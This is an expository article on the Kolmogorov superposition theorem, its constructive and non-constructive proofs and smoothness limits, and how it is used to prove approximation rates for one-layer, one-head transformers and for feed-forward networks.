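# The Kolmogorov representation theorem and approximation rates for small transformers

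## Approximation, rates and one-layer transformers: the ideas needed

In 1957 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of several variables can be built from continuous functions of a single variable and addition. Since 2023 several research groups have used this result, the Kolmogorov representation theorem, to study transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. They have proved that a transformer with only one attention layer and one attention head can approximate a very wide range of input–output relationships, and some of the proofs give a formula for how large the network must be. This work belongs to approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can stand in for complicated ones.

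### Existence, size and training

An approximation problem starts from a target, the function we want to reproduce, such as one that maps six sensor readings to a temperature or an English sentence to a German one. The candidates for reproducing it form a family, such as all networks of one design with all possible weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this family the hypothesis space. The survey adds a norm, which measures the distance between a candidate and the target, and a budget m, which caps the size of the candidates.

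The size of an approximation error depends on the norm used to measure it. A network that reproduces the target exactly on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and is off by 1 on the rest has a maximum error of 1 and an average error of 0.001. Theorems about neural networks may bound either error, and a network can satisfy a bound on the average error and still fail badly on rare inputs.

One can then ask whether good weights exist, how large the network must be to have them, and whether training finds them. A proof that answers one of these questions usually leaves the other two open.

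Universal approximation theorems are about existence. A family of functions has the universal approximation property if, for every continuous target and every tolerance ε, some member of the family lies within ε of the target. Karl Weierstrass published a theorem in 1885 showing that polynomials have this property. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer have it too. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs, and each neuron applies a fixed one-variable function, the activation function, to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that these networks are universal when the activation function is continuous and tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞.

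His argument, which Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) reproduce in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, is by contradiction. If the networks could not approximate some continuous function, a general theorem of functional analysis would supply a non-zero way of weighting the input space, with positive and negative parts, against which every neuron sums to zero. As a neuron is made steeper, it approaches a function that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The weighting would therefore have to cancel out on each side of every such boundary, and only the zero weighting does that. The argument does not give the network's weights or the number of neurons needed.

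For functions of one variable, a simpler construction gives both. Suppose the target f, on the interval from 0 to 1, is Lipschitz with constant C, meaning that its value never changes by more than C times the change in its input. To approximate f within a tolerance ε, we cut the interval into m equal pieces, where m is C/ε rounded up, and on each piece use the value of f at the left end. A network with one neuron per piece produces this staircase, and each neuron's weight is the height of its step. The error is at most C/m, which is no more than ε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network needs 100 neurons.

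An approximation rate is an upper bound, for each budget m, on the smallest error that any candidate within that budget can reach. The bound falls to zero as m grows.

Neither kind of result involves training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a finite set of examples. Even if good weights exist, training may not find them, and the examples may be too few to identify them.

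### Jackson's theorem as the model of a rate

Universality alone gives no rate of approximation. Kiselman (1999) proves in *Approximation by polynomials* that for any sequence of positive numbers decreasing to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1 whose best polynomial error at every degree m is at least the m-th number in the sequence. The construction adds up oscillating polynomials of degree 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with the gaps between successive numbers as coefficients. No single rate holds for all continuous functions, so proving a rate requires assuming more than continuity about the target.

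Dunham Jackson assumed smoothness, in the 1911 Göttingen thesis that Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Jackson inequality* gives as the origin of the result. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, take his theorem as the pattern for their own theorem about transformers. For polynomials with m coefficients on the interval from 0 to 1, it reads

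smallest possible maximum error ≤ c_α · C(f) / m^α

The number α is how many continuous derivatives of the target f the bound uses. C(f) is the largest absolute value of any of the first α derivatives, and the constant c_α depends only on α. Only C(f) depends on the target, and it measures the target's complexity, since functions with small derivatives are easy to approximate by polynomials. A bound that combines a complexity measure of the target with a decreasing function of the budget is called a Jackson-type rate. Other families of candidates use other complexity measures, and much of the work in proving a rate for transformers is finding a suitable one.

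The lecture notes *Polynomial approximation and interpolation*, from the University of Maryland, contain a version with explicit constants for the interval from −1 to 1. If f has k continuous derivatives, polynomials of degree n (with n at least k − 1) reach a maximum error of at most

(π/2)^k · max|f^(k)| / [(n+1) · n · … · (n−k+2)]

For f(x) = sin x, every derivative is at most 1 in absolute value, so the bound depends only on the degree and the number of derivatives used.

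| Derivatives used (k) | Bound at degree 10 | Bound at degree 20 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.075 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.0059 | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.00049 | 8.1 times |
| 4 | 0.00077 | 0.000042 | 18 times |

Doubling the degree roughly halves the bound that uses one derivative and divides the bound that uses four by 18. These are only upper bounds, and they are very loose for sin x, where the best error at degree 10 is about 2 × 10^(−11).

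The function |x| has a corner at zero, so the faster bounds do not apply to it. The bound for k = 1 still does, because the corner can be rounded off as tightly as we like while keeping the slope between −1 and 1. According to MathWorld's *Bernstein's Constant*, the best error for |x| at a large even degree n is close to 0.28/n. This is about 0.028 at degree 10 and 0.014 at degree 20, and halving the error again requires doubling the degree again.

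Jackson's theorem alone does not rule out that some rough functions are also easy to approximate. Inverse theorems, which Sergei Bernstein began to prove around 1912, address this. They work best for periodic functions approximated by sums of sines and cosines up to frequency m. If the best error falls at least as fast as a constant times m^(−(k+β)), with β strictly between 0 and 1, then the target has k continuous derivatives and the k-th is Hölder continuous with exponent β, meaning that changing the input by h changes that derivative by at most a constant times |h|^β.

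Kiselman's proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which says that if a sum of sines and cosines with frequencies up to m stays between −M and M, its slope is never steeper than m·M. Kiselman writes the target as a rough approximation plus corrections with frequencies up to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Because the approximation errors fall quickly, the corrections are small enough that, by Bernstein's bound, the derivatives of all the terms add up to the derivative of the target.

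Jackson's and Bernstein's theorems together characterise exactly which periodic functions are easy to approximate. On an interval, smoothness and approximation rate match less closely. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Approximation of functions, direct and inverse theorems* gives the example √(1 − t²), the upper half of a circle. Polynomials of degree below n approximate it with an error under 2/(πn), the rate expected for a function with bounded slope, although the curve becomes vertical at both ends. If targets with a certain structure are known to be easy for a transformer to approximate, an inverse theorem would show that no others are.

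### The curse of dimensionality

All these examples have one input variable. The staircase extends to d variables if we cut the unit cube into small cubes of side δ and store one value for each. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a network that does this with on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons. For δ = 0.1, there are 10 cubes with one variable, 100 with two and 1,000,000 with six. For δ = 0.01, there are 100, 10,000 and 10^12.

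With n cells, each cell has sides of length n^(−1/d), so the error for a Lipschitz function falls only like n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes twice as many cells with one variable, four times as many with two and 64 times as many with six. For text, even a toy sequence of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by four numbers, has 32 variables, so halving the error would take about four billion times as many cells.

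The error falls faster for smoother functions. According to *Approximation of Functions* (2026), it falls like n^(−s/d) for functions of d variables with s continuous derivatives, where n is the number of function values the method may use. With six variables and s = 3, the rate is n^(−1/2), much faster than the n^(−1/6) for s = 1. But the constant in front can grow quickly with d, and the same work shows that approximation in the maximum norm suffers from the curse of dimensionality even for a class of infinitely differentiable functions.

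*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the curse of dimensionality comes from the class of target functions, whatever the approximation method. It concludes that one must assume more about the targets, for instance that they are compositions of simpler functions. In 1993 Andrew Barron found another such assumption, a condition on the target's Fourier transform. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that under this condition, a network with one hidden layer of m neurons can reach a root-mean-square error of order m^(−1/2), with the same exponent for any number of variables.

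An apparent counterexample relies partly on Kolmogorov's theorem. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) describes a network design with three parameters whose error can be made arbitrarily small. The theorem reduces functions of many variables to functions of one, so a network of fixed size then suffices for any continuous target in any number of variables. However, the information about the target is stored in the digits of the weights, which must be extremely precise, so the number of weights is no longer a fair measure of the network's size.

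High dimension can also slow training. According to *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025), the space of Lipschitz functions is so large that optimisation unsurprisingly suffers from the curse of dimensionality on some targets in it.

### A transformer with one layer and one head

A transformer maps a sequence to a sequence. In a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, and a lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The theory usually starts with the embeddings. The input is a sequence x(1), …, x(τ) of τ tokens, each a list of d numbers, and the network produces an output y(t) for each position t. The target is a set of functions H_1, …, H_τ, one for each position, each of which may depend on all τ·d input numbers.

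Attention, the central operation in a transformer, ignores order: shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. To make order count, designers add to each token a position encoding, a vector that depends on the token's position. Jiang and Li require only that encoded tokens from different positions lie in regions that do not overlap. If each token is a single number between 0 and 1, adding 2t to the token at position t is enough. The first token then lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 4 and 5, so the value determines the position.

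A feed-forward block f̂ now processes each encoded token separately and returns a list h(s) = f̂(x(s)) of n numbers. Three matrices of weights act on this list. W_Q produces the token's query and W_K its key, both of length m_h, while W_V produces its value, of length m_v. For the output at position t, the layer multiplies the query of token t entry by entry with the key of each token s and adds up the products, which gives one score for every s. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, their weighted sum is about 14.2. A second feed-forward block F̂ turns the weighted sum into the output. Written out, the network computes

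Ĥ_t(x) = F̂( Σ_s softmax[ W_Q h(t) · W_K h(·) ](s) · W_V h(s) )

The dot in h(·) means that softmax compares the scores of all positions before one picks out the weight for position s.

"Small" here means that the network has one attention layer and one head (a single set of the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V), whereas language models stack many layers with many heads in each. The network can still have many weights. In Jiang and Li's theorem, the query length m_h and the size of the feed-forward blocks both grow as the error shrinks, while some other proofs also keep the width fixed. Jiang and Li leave out two standard parts of a working transformer: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps.

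Their targets have the same form as the network, with arbitrary continuous functions in place of the trainable parts:

H_t(x) = F( Σ_s softmax[ ρ(x(t), x(·)) ](s) · f(x(s)) )

The function f turns each token into a list of numbers, F turns the weighted sum into the output, and ρ, the temporal coupling, gives the score for a pair of tokens. The network's own score is always a sum of m_h products, each of one number computed from token t and one computed from token s, which limits how well it can copy ρ. If tokens are single numbers u and v, the coupling u·v needs one product, and (u − v)² = u² − 2uv + v² needs three. Some other couplings need infinitely many, so the network can only approximate them.

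Jiang and Li prove that every continuous target on position-encoded sequences has this form, provided that f may return 2τd + 1 numbers for each token. This count comes from Kolmogorov's theorem. For the toy sequence of eight tokens with four numbers each, the theorem is applied to 32 variables and gives 65 numbers per token.

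## The Kolmogorov theorem and what its proof constructs

Kolmogorov's theorem concerns continuous functions on the unit cube, where each of d variables lies between 0 and 1. For every d from 2 upwards there are continuous one-variable functions ψ_{q,p}, with q running from 1 to 2d+1 and p from 1 to d, such that every continuous function f on the cube has the form

f(x_1, …, x_d) = Σ_q g_q( ψ_{q,1}(x_1) + … + ψ_{q,d}(x_d) )

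with continuous one-variable functions g_q. The inner functions ψ_{q,p} are the same for every target. Only the 2d+1 outer functions g_q depend on f. With two variables there are ten inner functions and five outer ones. With the 32 variables of the toy sequence there are 2,080 inner functions.

For some targets a formula of this kind is easy to find. Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, gives one for the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

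xy = e^( log(x+1) + log(y+1) ) − (x + 1/2) − (y + 1/2)

The logarithms work for this product but would not help with most other functions, whereas the same Kolmogorov inner functions have to work for every continuous target.

Braun and Griebel (2009) also mention a geometric reading of the theorem in *On a constructive proof of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem*. The inner sums turn each point of the cube into a list of 2d+1 numbers. Different points get different lists, because otherwise every target function would have to take the same value at both points. The inner functions therefore place the cube in (2d+1)-dimensional space as a crumpled d-dimensional surface, positioned so that every continuous function on the surface is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate. According to Morris, 2d+1 is the smallest number of terms that works.

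George Lorentz later observed that one outer function is enough. Suppose all inner sums lie between 0 and 1. Adding 2q to the q-th sum moves the sums for different q into separate intervals, so a single function g can equal a shifted copy of g_1 on one interval, of g_2 on the next, and so on.

The theorem settled a question from David Hilbert's list of 23 problems, presented in Paris in 1900. Algebraic substitutions reduce the general equation of the seventh degree to x^7 + ax^3 + bx^2 + cx + 1 = 0, whose solution depends on the three coefficients a, b and c. Hilbert conjectured in his 13th problem that no combination of continuous functions of two variables could express this solution. In 1956 Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of three variables are enough to build all continuous functions of more variables. In 1957 his student Vladimir Arnold, then 19, showed that functions of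 two variables are enough, which refuted the conjecture. Kolmogorov's theorem, published soon afterwards, showed that continuous functions of one variable and addition are enough.

### Whole tokens as variables

The theorem also holds for variables that are not numbers. Ostrand (1965), in *Dimension of Metric Spaces and Hilbert's Problem 13*, pointed out that the proof uses only two properties of the interval from 0 to 1, that it is compact and that it has dimension 1, and replaced the intervals with compact metric spaces of any finite dimension. A metric space is a set with a distance between its points, and the closed, bounded subsets of ordinary space are compact. Dimension here means covering dimension, the smallest k for which arbitrarily small patches can cover the space with no point in more than k+1 of them. For example, a wall has dimension 2, and bricks can cover it with at most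 three meeting at any point.

Applied to a sequence of τ tokens, each from a compact set of dimension d, Ostrand's theorem gives

H(x(1), …, x(τ)) = Σ_q g_q( ψ_{q,1}(x(1)) + … + ψ_{q,τ}(x(τ)) )

with 2τd+1 outer functions. Each inner function now takes a whole token and returns one number. *On the representation by linear superpositions* (2015) gives the case of a single space, where the inner sum disappears and 2d+1 functions on the space are enough.

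If the tokens fill a cube, we can get the same formula from Kolmogorov's theorem by adding up the inner functions that belong to each token. Ostrand's theorem needs fewer outer functions when the tokens lie in a lower-dimensional set. The toy sequence of eight tokens needs 65 outer functions in general, but 17 are enough if the possible tokens all lie on a curve, which has dimension 1.

With a finite vocabulary, the dimension is 0 and one outer function suffices. If the words of a 1,000-word vocabulary are numbered from 000 to 999, the numbers for an eight-token sequence can be written one after another as the digits of a single decimal. This decimal identifies the sequence and is a sum with one term per token. The single outer function can still be complicated, because it has to assign a value to each of 10^24 decimals.

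### The proof for two variables

The proof builds the outer functions by repeated correction. Each round reproduces part of the target, and the remaining error becomes the target for the next round.

The proof starts by covering the unit square with small squares. Morris's version cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal pieces and forms five families of longer intervals by deleting every fifth piece, starting at a different piece for each family. The families for N = 10 are as follows.

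| Family | Gaps | Intervals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.1, 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.5, 0.6–1 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2, 0.6–0.7 | 0–0.1, 0.2–0.6, 0.7–1 |
| 3 | 0.2–0.3, 0.7–0.8 | 0–0.2, 0.3–0.7, 0.8–1 |
| 4 | 0.3–0.4, 0.8–0.9 | 0–0.3, 0.4–0.8, 0.9–1 |
| 5 | 0.4–0.5, 0.9–1 | 0–0.4, 0.5–0.9 |

Pairing the intervals of one family along both axes gives blocks separated by gaps, an arrangement Arnold called a town. Some blocks at the edges are rectangles, but we will call them all squares. Any number between 0 and 1 falls into the gaps of at most one family. A point (x, y) therefore misses the squares of at most two families, one because of x and one because of y, and lies in a square of at least three of the five.

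The inner functions give each square of a family its own number. Let φ take the values 1, 2 and 3 on the successive intervals of a family and rise linearly across the gaps, and let the inner sum be φ(x) + √2·φ(y). The four squares of family 1 then get the sums 2.41, 3.41, 3.83 and 4.83. No two squares of a family share a sum, because for whole numbers a, b, a′ and b′, a + b√2 = a′ + b′√2 only if a = a′ and b = b′. The family's outer function can therefore equal, at each square's number, a third of the target's value at the centre of that square. It is linear between these numbers.

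At the point (0.25, 0.62), the target xy is 0.155. The point lies in squares of families 1, 4 and 5, with centres (0.3, 0.8), (0.15, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.7). A third of xy at these centres is 0.080, 0.030 and 0.047, which add up to 0.157, close to the target. Families 2 and 3 add error. In family 2, y falls into a gap and the inner sum is 5.11. This lies between the numbers assigned to two squares that don't contain the point, centred at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.05, 0.85), so the outer function returns a mixture of their values, 0.027. Family 3 adds 0.028 in the same way. The total is 0.211, so the first round leaves an error of 0.056 at this point.

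The proof has to bound this error for every target and every point. *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (Actor and Knepley, 2017) gives the calculation. Let M be the largest absolute value of the target. The squares are made small enough that the target varies by at most M/6 within each one. For xy this means cutting the interval into 46 pieces instead of ten. Three families that contain the point together reproduce the target with an error of at most M/6. Each of the other two can add or subtract up to M/3. The new error is therefore at most M/6 + 2M/3 = 5M/6.

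At this rate it takes 26 rounds to bring the error down to 1 percent of M. Using ever smaller squares shrinks the M/6 towards zero but leaves the 2M/3 from the gaps, so the factor approaches 2/3, which would give 12 rounds. For d variables the published factor is (2d+1)/(2d+2), so the toy sequence, which has 32 variables, needs 302 rounds. The same count explains why there are 2d+1 families, since a point can fall into the gaps of d families and at least d+1 others are needed to outnumber them.

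The corrections to any one outer function are at most M/3 in the first round, 5/6 of that in the second, and so on, so they add up to at most 2M. Because these bounds form a convergent geometric series, the sum of the corrections is continuous, and the formula holds exactly in the limit.

Each round needs finer squares than the one before, but the theorem requires a single set of inner functions for all rounds and all targets. Kolmogorov therefore built the inner functions level by level. At each level, he gave every interval a range of allowed values short enough that the inner sums of different squares in a family cannot overlap. The smaller intervals of the next level get shorter ranges inside these. In the limit, the ranges determine each inner function uniquely. The resulting functions are continuous, and their sums separate the squares in each family at every level.

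Without such margins the separation can disappear in the limit. Actor and Knepley show this with staircases that separate the squares at every level but approach a straight line as the steps shrink. In the limit each of the five inner sums is x + √2·y plus a constant. Since x + √2·y equals 0.5 at both (0.5, 0) and (0, √2/4), the five inner sums are the same at both points, and so is the output for any choice of outer functions. Even f(x, y) = x can't be represented this way, because it is 0.5 at the first point and 0 at the second.

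### Almost every choice of inner functions works

Around 1970, Jean-Pierre Kahane and Torbjörn Hedberg found a proof that does not construct the inner functions. It treats each list of five continuous functions on the interval as a point in a space, where two lists are close if their corresponding functions are close everywhere.

Morris's account uses a single outer function g for all five families. For a target whose largest absolute value is 1, a set of five inner functions is called good if some g with values between −1/7 and 1/7 leaves an error below 7/8. We can show that a set is good by letting g be 1/7 on squares where the target is positive and −1/7 where it is negative. Where the target equals 1, at least three families contribute 1/7 and the other two contribute at least −1/7 each, so the error is at most 1 − 3/7 + 2/7 = 6/7.

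The good sets form an open dense subset. The subset is open because a small enough change to a good set leaves it good. It is dense because there is a good set as close as we like to any set of five functions. To find one, we flatten each function to a constant on each short interval of its family, with different rational constants on different intervals. This hardly alters the function, because a continuous function barely changes over a very short interval. The flattened functions separate the squares just as the staircases did.

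René-Louis Baire proved in 1899 that in a complete space (one with no missing limit points), the sets in any sequence of open dense subsets share a dense set of points. We can apply this to a sequence of targets that comes arbitrarily close to every target, such as the polynomials with rational coefficients, scaled to a largest value of 1. A single set of five inner functions is then good for all of them. Any other target of that size lies within 1/72 of one in the sequence, and 7/8 + 1/72 = 8/9. Each round therefore cuts the error of any target to at most 8/9 of its previous value, and 40 rounds bring it below 1 percent.

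The argument shows that an outer function exists for almost all choices of inner functions, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it. "Almost all" is meant in a topological sense, not a probabilistic one, and the exceptions form a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Kahane worked with non-decreasing functions. *Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019), a Portuguese textbook on learning theory, reproduces his argument and notes that almost all functions in that space are strictly increasing.

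Yet the proof does not produce an example. We can't get one from familiar functions either, because sets of polynomials, sines or exponentials are all among the exceptions, for reasons related to smoothness.

### Formulas for the inner functions

David Sprecher spent decades simplifying the theorem and making it computable. In his version, the inner functions are shifted and rescaled copies of one increasing function ψ. The q-th inner sum is λ_1·ψ(x_1 + qa) + … + λ_d·ψ(x_d + qa), with explicit constants a and λ_p. In 1996 and 1997 he published an algorithm for computing ψ and the outer functions.

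Sprecher's formula for ψ contained an error. It defined ψ digit by digit, with x written in some base γ. Braun and Griebel calculate that for two variables and base 10, the formula gives ψ(0.58999) = 0.55175 but ψ(0.59) = 0.55. The function is neither increasing nor continuous, and the convergence proof needs both properties. Mario Köppen proposed a corrected formula in 2002 without proving that it works. Braun and Griebel proved that it does, and then showed that Sprecher's algorithm converges with the corrected function.

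Köppen's function ψ shows how strange inner functions are. If x has one digit, ψ(x) = x. In base γ with d variables, a digit i in the k-th place adds i/γ^β(k), where β(k) = 1 + d + … + d^(k−1), except that the largest digit triggers an averaging rule that keeps the function continuous. For d = 2 and γ = 10, one unit in each of the first five places adds 10^(−1), 10^(−3), 10^(−7), 10^(−15) and 10^(−31) respectively. So ψ(0.5) = 0.5, ψ(0.58) = 0.508, ψ(0.59) = 0.5545 and ψ(0.6) = 0.6. Changing the fifth digit of x by one typically changes ψ(x) by 10^(−31), which is too small to detect in ordinary computer arithmetic with its precision of about 16 digits.

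Each round of the algorithm evaluates the remaining error at every grid point whose coordinates have k digits and stores the values in the outer functions. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the target, but k does depend on it and can be very large if the target oscillates. The grid has γ^(kd) points. With k = 2 and the smallest base the theorem allows, γ = 2d+2, this is 1,296 points for two variables and about 5.7 × 10^13 for six. Braun and Griebel call the algorithm highly inefficient in high dimensions.

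They also describe their proof as, to their knowledge, the first correct constructive one. Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich (1993), in *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov's Theorem (and Their Possible Relation to Neural Networks)*, had already proved a version in constructive mathematics, where an existence proof must come with an algorithm. They started from an older proof by Sprecher, whose explicit formulas no computer can follow because they involve infinite sequences. Another, subtler problem is that no algorithm can always decide whether one real number is at most another from increasingly accurate approximations to both. To find the interval that contains x, Nakamura and colleagues used a weaker test that always finishes. Given a < b, it returns either x < b or x > a, and either answer is acceptable when both are true. They obtained one algorithm for ψ and another that computes the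 outer function from the target to any accuracy, but concede that the algorithms are too complicated for practical use.

### Limits on smoothness

Many of these difficulties come from the roughness of the functions. Köppen's ψ is Hölder continuous with exponent log 2/log γ, which is about 0.3 for base γ = 10. Buma Fridman proved in 1967 that the inner functions can be chosen to be Lipschitz with constant 1. Actor and Knepley published the first algorithm for such a function 50 years later. At each level, the algorithm splits the intervals that are still too long by opening a gap in the middle of each. The function may rise across these gaps with a slope below 1. Before opening them, the algorithm fills in gaps elsewhere so that every number still lies in the intervals of at least 2d of the 2d+1 families. Actor and Knepley ran 11 levels on a laptop and left the outer functions for later work.

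Lipschitz functions can have corners, and some roughness is unavoidable. Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that for every r, there are functions of d variables with r continuous derivatives that cannot be expressed by combining functions of fewer variables that also have r continuous derivatives. The representation therefore fails if the target, the inner functions and the outer functions must all have continuous derivatives.

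The inner and outer functions cannot all be well-behaved for every target, as a counting argument shows. Specifying a function of two variables with slopes of at most 1 to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² numbers, one for each grid cell. The inner functions are the same for all targets, so only the outer functions can encode the differences between targets. Five outer functions with slopes of at most C can encode only about 5C/ε numbers, which is too few once ε is small. So no single limit on the slopes of the outer functions can hold for all these targets. For d variables, the same argument rules out a common Hölder bound with any exponent above 1/d, or 1/32 for the toy sequence, so the outer functions must be allowed to become rougher as d grows.

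This count does not rule out smooth inner functions with arbitrarily rough outer functions, because a rough function can store any amount of information. Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin ruled out this case in the 1960s by proving that if the inner sums have continuous derivatives, then some polynomial has no representation with continuous outer functions.

The reason is easiest to see when the inner sums are linear. Suppose f(x, y) = g_1(x) + g_2(y). Then f(0,0) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(1,1) must be zero, since each value of g_1 and g_2 appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For f = xy the result is 1, so xy does not have this form. With five linear inner sums, we choose for each one a nonzero step in (x, y) that leaves it unchanged. Starting from any point, we can reach 32 points by taking different subsets of these steps. We add the values of f where the number of steps is even and subtract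 them where it is odd. The total is zero if f is a sum of outer functions of the five inner sums, but it is not zero for every polynomial of degree five. Smooth functions are nearly linear at small scales, which suggests a similar obstruction for smooth inner sums. The full proof has to do more, because an outer function that is only continuous can magnify small departures from linearity.

### Smooth functions that represent approximately

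Vitushkin's theorems rule out exact representation with smooth functions, so later work has looked for approximate versions. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C²-Smoothness* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for inner and outer functions with two continuous derivatives. The construction uses N terms instead of 2d+1, and its error falls like N^(−α) for targets that are Hölder continuous with exponent α.

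Their construction uses many families of intervals instead of many rounds of correction. The intervals in each family are slightly shorter than 1/N, with gaps of 1/N² between them. The N families are copies of one another, shifted so that a number falls into the gaps of just one. A point in the cube therefore misses the small cubes of at most d of the N families, so the gaps affect only a share d/N of the sum, which is small when N is large. In the remaining families, the error is the variation of the target within a cube of side about 1/N, which is of order N^(−α). Braun and Griebel's bound shows the same effect. With 40 families instead of five, the error for two variables falls by a factor of nearly ten per round if the squares are small enough.

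The rate N^(−α) has no d in the exponent, but it does not beat the curse of dimensionality, because N counts only the outer functions. Each family has about N^d small cubes, and its outer function must handle all of them. For N = 100, the N families together have about a million cubes with two variables and 10^14 with six. The weights λ_p in the inner sums also shrink, the smallest like N^(1−d), so the outer functions must be sensitive to very small differences in their input.

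Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh published a similar scheme in 2003, with a claimed error of order 1/N using only about N^(3/2) parameters, whatever the number of variables. It relied on inner and outer functions whose first four derivatives stay below a constant that does not depend on N. Song and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because the functions have to cross narrower gaps as N grows, so their derivatives grow with powers of N.

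### What the proofs leave uncomputed

Mathematicians call different versions of this theorem non-constructive for largely unrelated reasons. The proof by Kahane and Hedberg does not construct the inner functions. Köppen's formula supplies them, as does Fridman's function in Actor and Knepley's algorithm. Because the inner functions do not depend on the target function, they need to be constructed only once for each number of variables.

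The outer functions are harder to obtain, even when a proof is constructive. Each round of Braun and Griebel's algorithm needs the largest value of the remaining error, a bound on how fast that error varies, and the target's value at every point of a grid that the algorithm chooses. Someone with a formula for the target can provide all this, but someone with only training examples cannot, because many continuous functions with different outer functions agree on any finite set of points. The exact outer functions are limits of the algorithm's successive approximations, so stopping after finitely many rounds also leaves an error.

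The formula also holds for discontinuous targets, with the same inner functions, as Ismailov (2026) notes in *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function using only addition and composition*. But there may be no procedure for constructing the outer function. For unbounded targets, Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Stability for Discontinuous Functions*, obtains it from Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice and guarantees that an object exists without giving a rule for finding it.

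A constructive proof about neural networks must also give the weights. Proofs based on Kolmogorov's theorem usually replace each of its one-variable functions with a small network. If a proof does this using a universal approximation theorem like Cybenko's, it gives no weights, even when the one-variable functions have explicit formulas. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant to neural networks in 1989, and Schmidt-Hieber (2021) lists the non-constructive proofs among the reasons for this view.

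This last gap is the easiest to close, since a staircase network has explicit weights. However, a staircase that closely follows an outer function needs at least one step for each small cube whose value differs from that of its neighbours on the line, so the number of steps, and hence the size of the network, can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

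## Proofs for feed-forward networks

Researchers applied Kolmogorov's theorem to feed-forward networks decades before they applied it to transformers. Most of their difficulties came from the outer functions, the only part of the representation that depends on the target function.

### The formula as a network

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that Kolmogorov's formula can be read as a feed-forward network. He used Sprecher's version, in which all the inner functions are shifted copies of one increasing function ψ. *On the Kolmogorov neural networks* (Ismayilova and Ismailov, 2023) describes this network layer by layer. The first hidden layer has d(2d+1) units, which compute ψ(x_p + qa) for every input x_p and every q. The second hidden layer has 2d+1 units. Unit q adds up d of these values with the weights λ_p and applies the outer function g_q, and the output unit adds the results.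 With six inputs, the layers have 78 and 13 units, and the network reproduces any continuous target exactly. If the target has several outputs, they can all use the same first layer, because the inner functions do not depend on the target.

Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks. They also explained why in a longer memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989).

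One objection is that the inner functions are too rough. A network that learns from examples has to treat similar inputs similarly, or it will neither generalise nor cope with noise, but Vitushkin and Henkin had proved that the inner functions cannot be smooth. A rough function also takes many digits to store. In Köppen's ψ for six variables and base 14, one unit in the third digit of an input typically adds only about 5 × 10^(−50) to the function's value. Ordinary computer arithmetic loses this digit, so the network could usually resolve each input only to within 1/196.

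The other objection concerns learning. Training an ordinary network adjusts the weights and leaves the activation function fixed, but in Hecht-Nielsen's network the weights are fixed and the activation functions g_q have to change with the target. No fixed set of parameters can generate every function that g_q might need to be. Poggio and Girosi add that describing the outer function takes at least as many bits as describing the target. Reed and Marks (1999) write in *Neural Smithing* that the difficulty of approximating the target shifts to finding the outer functions.

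Ismayilova and Ismailov later proved that a network of this shape can represent even unbounded functions. The existence of such a network therefore gives no information about the target and does not help anyone find it from examples.

Poggio and Girosi rejected only exact representation. They noted that Vitushkin's results leave open the possibility of good approximations by networks with several layers.

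### An approximate version with ordinary units

Kurková (1991) took up that possibility in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*. Her networks use sigmoid units, whose activation function tends to 0 on the left and to 1 on the right. A sum of sigmoids can closely approximate any staircase function. The rough functions in Kolmogorov's proof are limits of staircases, so an approximation can stop at a finite stage and replace each staircase with a sum of sigmoids. This answers both objections, because all the functions are smooth if the sigmoid is smooth, and the positions and heights of the steps are ordinary adjustable weights.

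Small errors in the inner functions might still cause large errors in the output, since the outer functions can magnify them. Reed and Marks mention work suggesting that approximating the inner functions does not yield an approximation of the target. Kurková's proof avoids the problem by fixing the approximate outer functions first. These are continuous, so their error stays small if the inner sums are accurate enough. The accuracy required can be extreme, though. If an outer function has a slope of a million, the inner sums must be correct to 10^(−8) to keep its error below 0.01.

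This argument gives no network size. Kurková (1992), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks*, obtained one with a simpler construction that uses m families of intervals, where m is at least 2d+1 and can be much larger. The gaps between intervals add an error of about d/(m−d), for the same reason as in the later construction of Song and colleagues. With two variables and 41 families, the error is about 5 percent, and one round of correction is enough.

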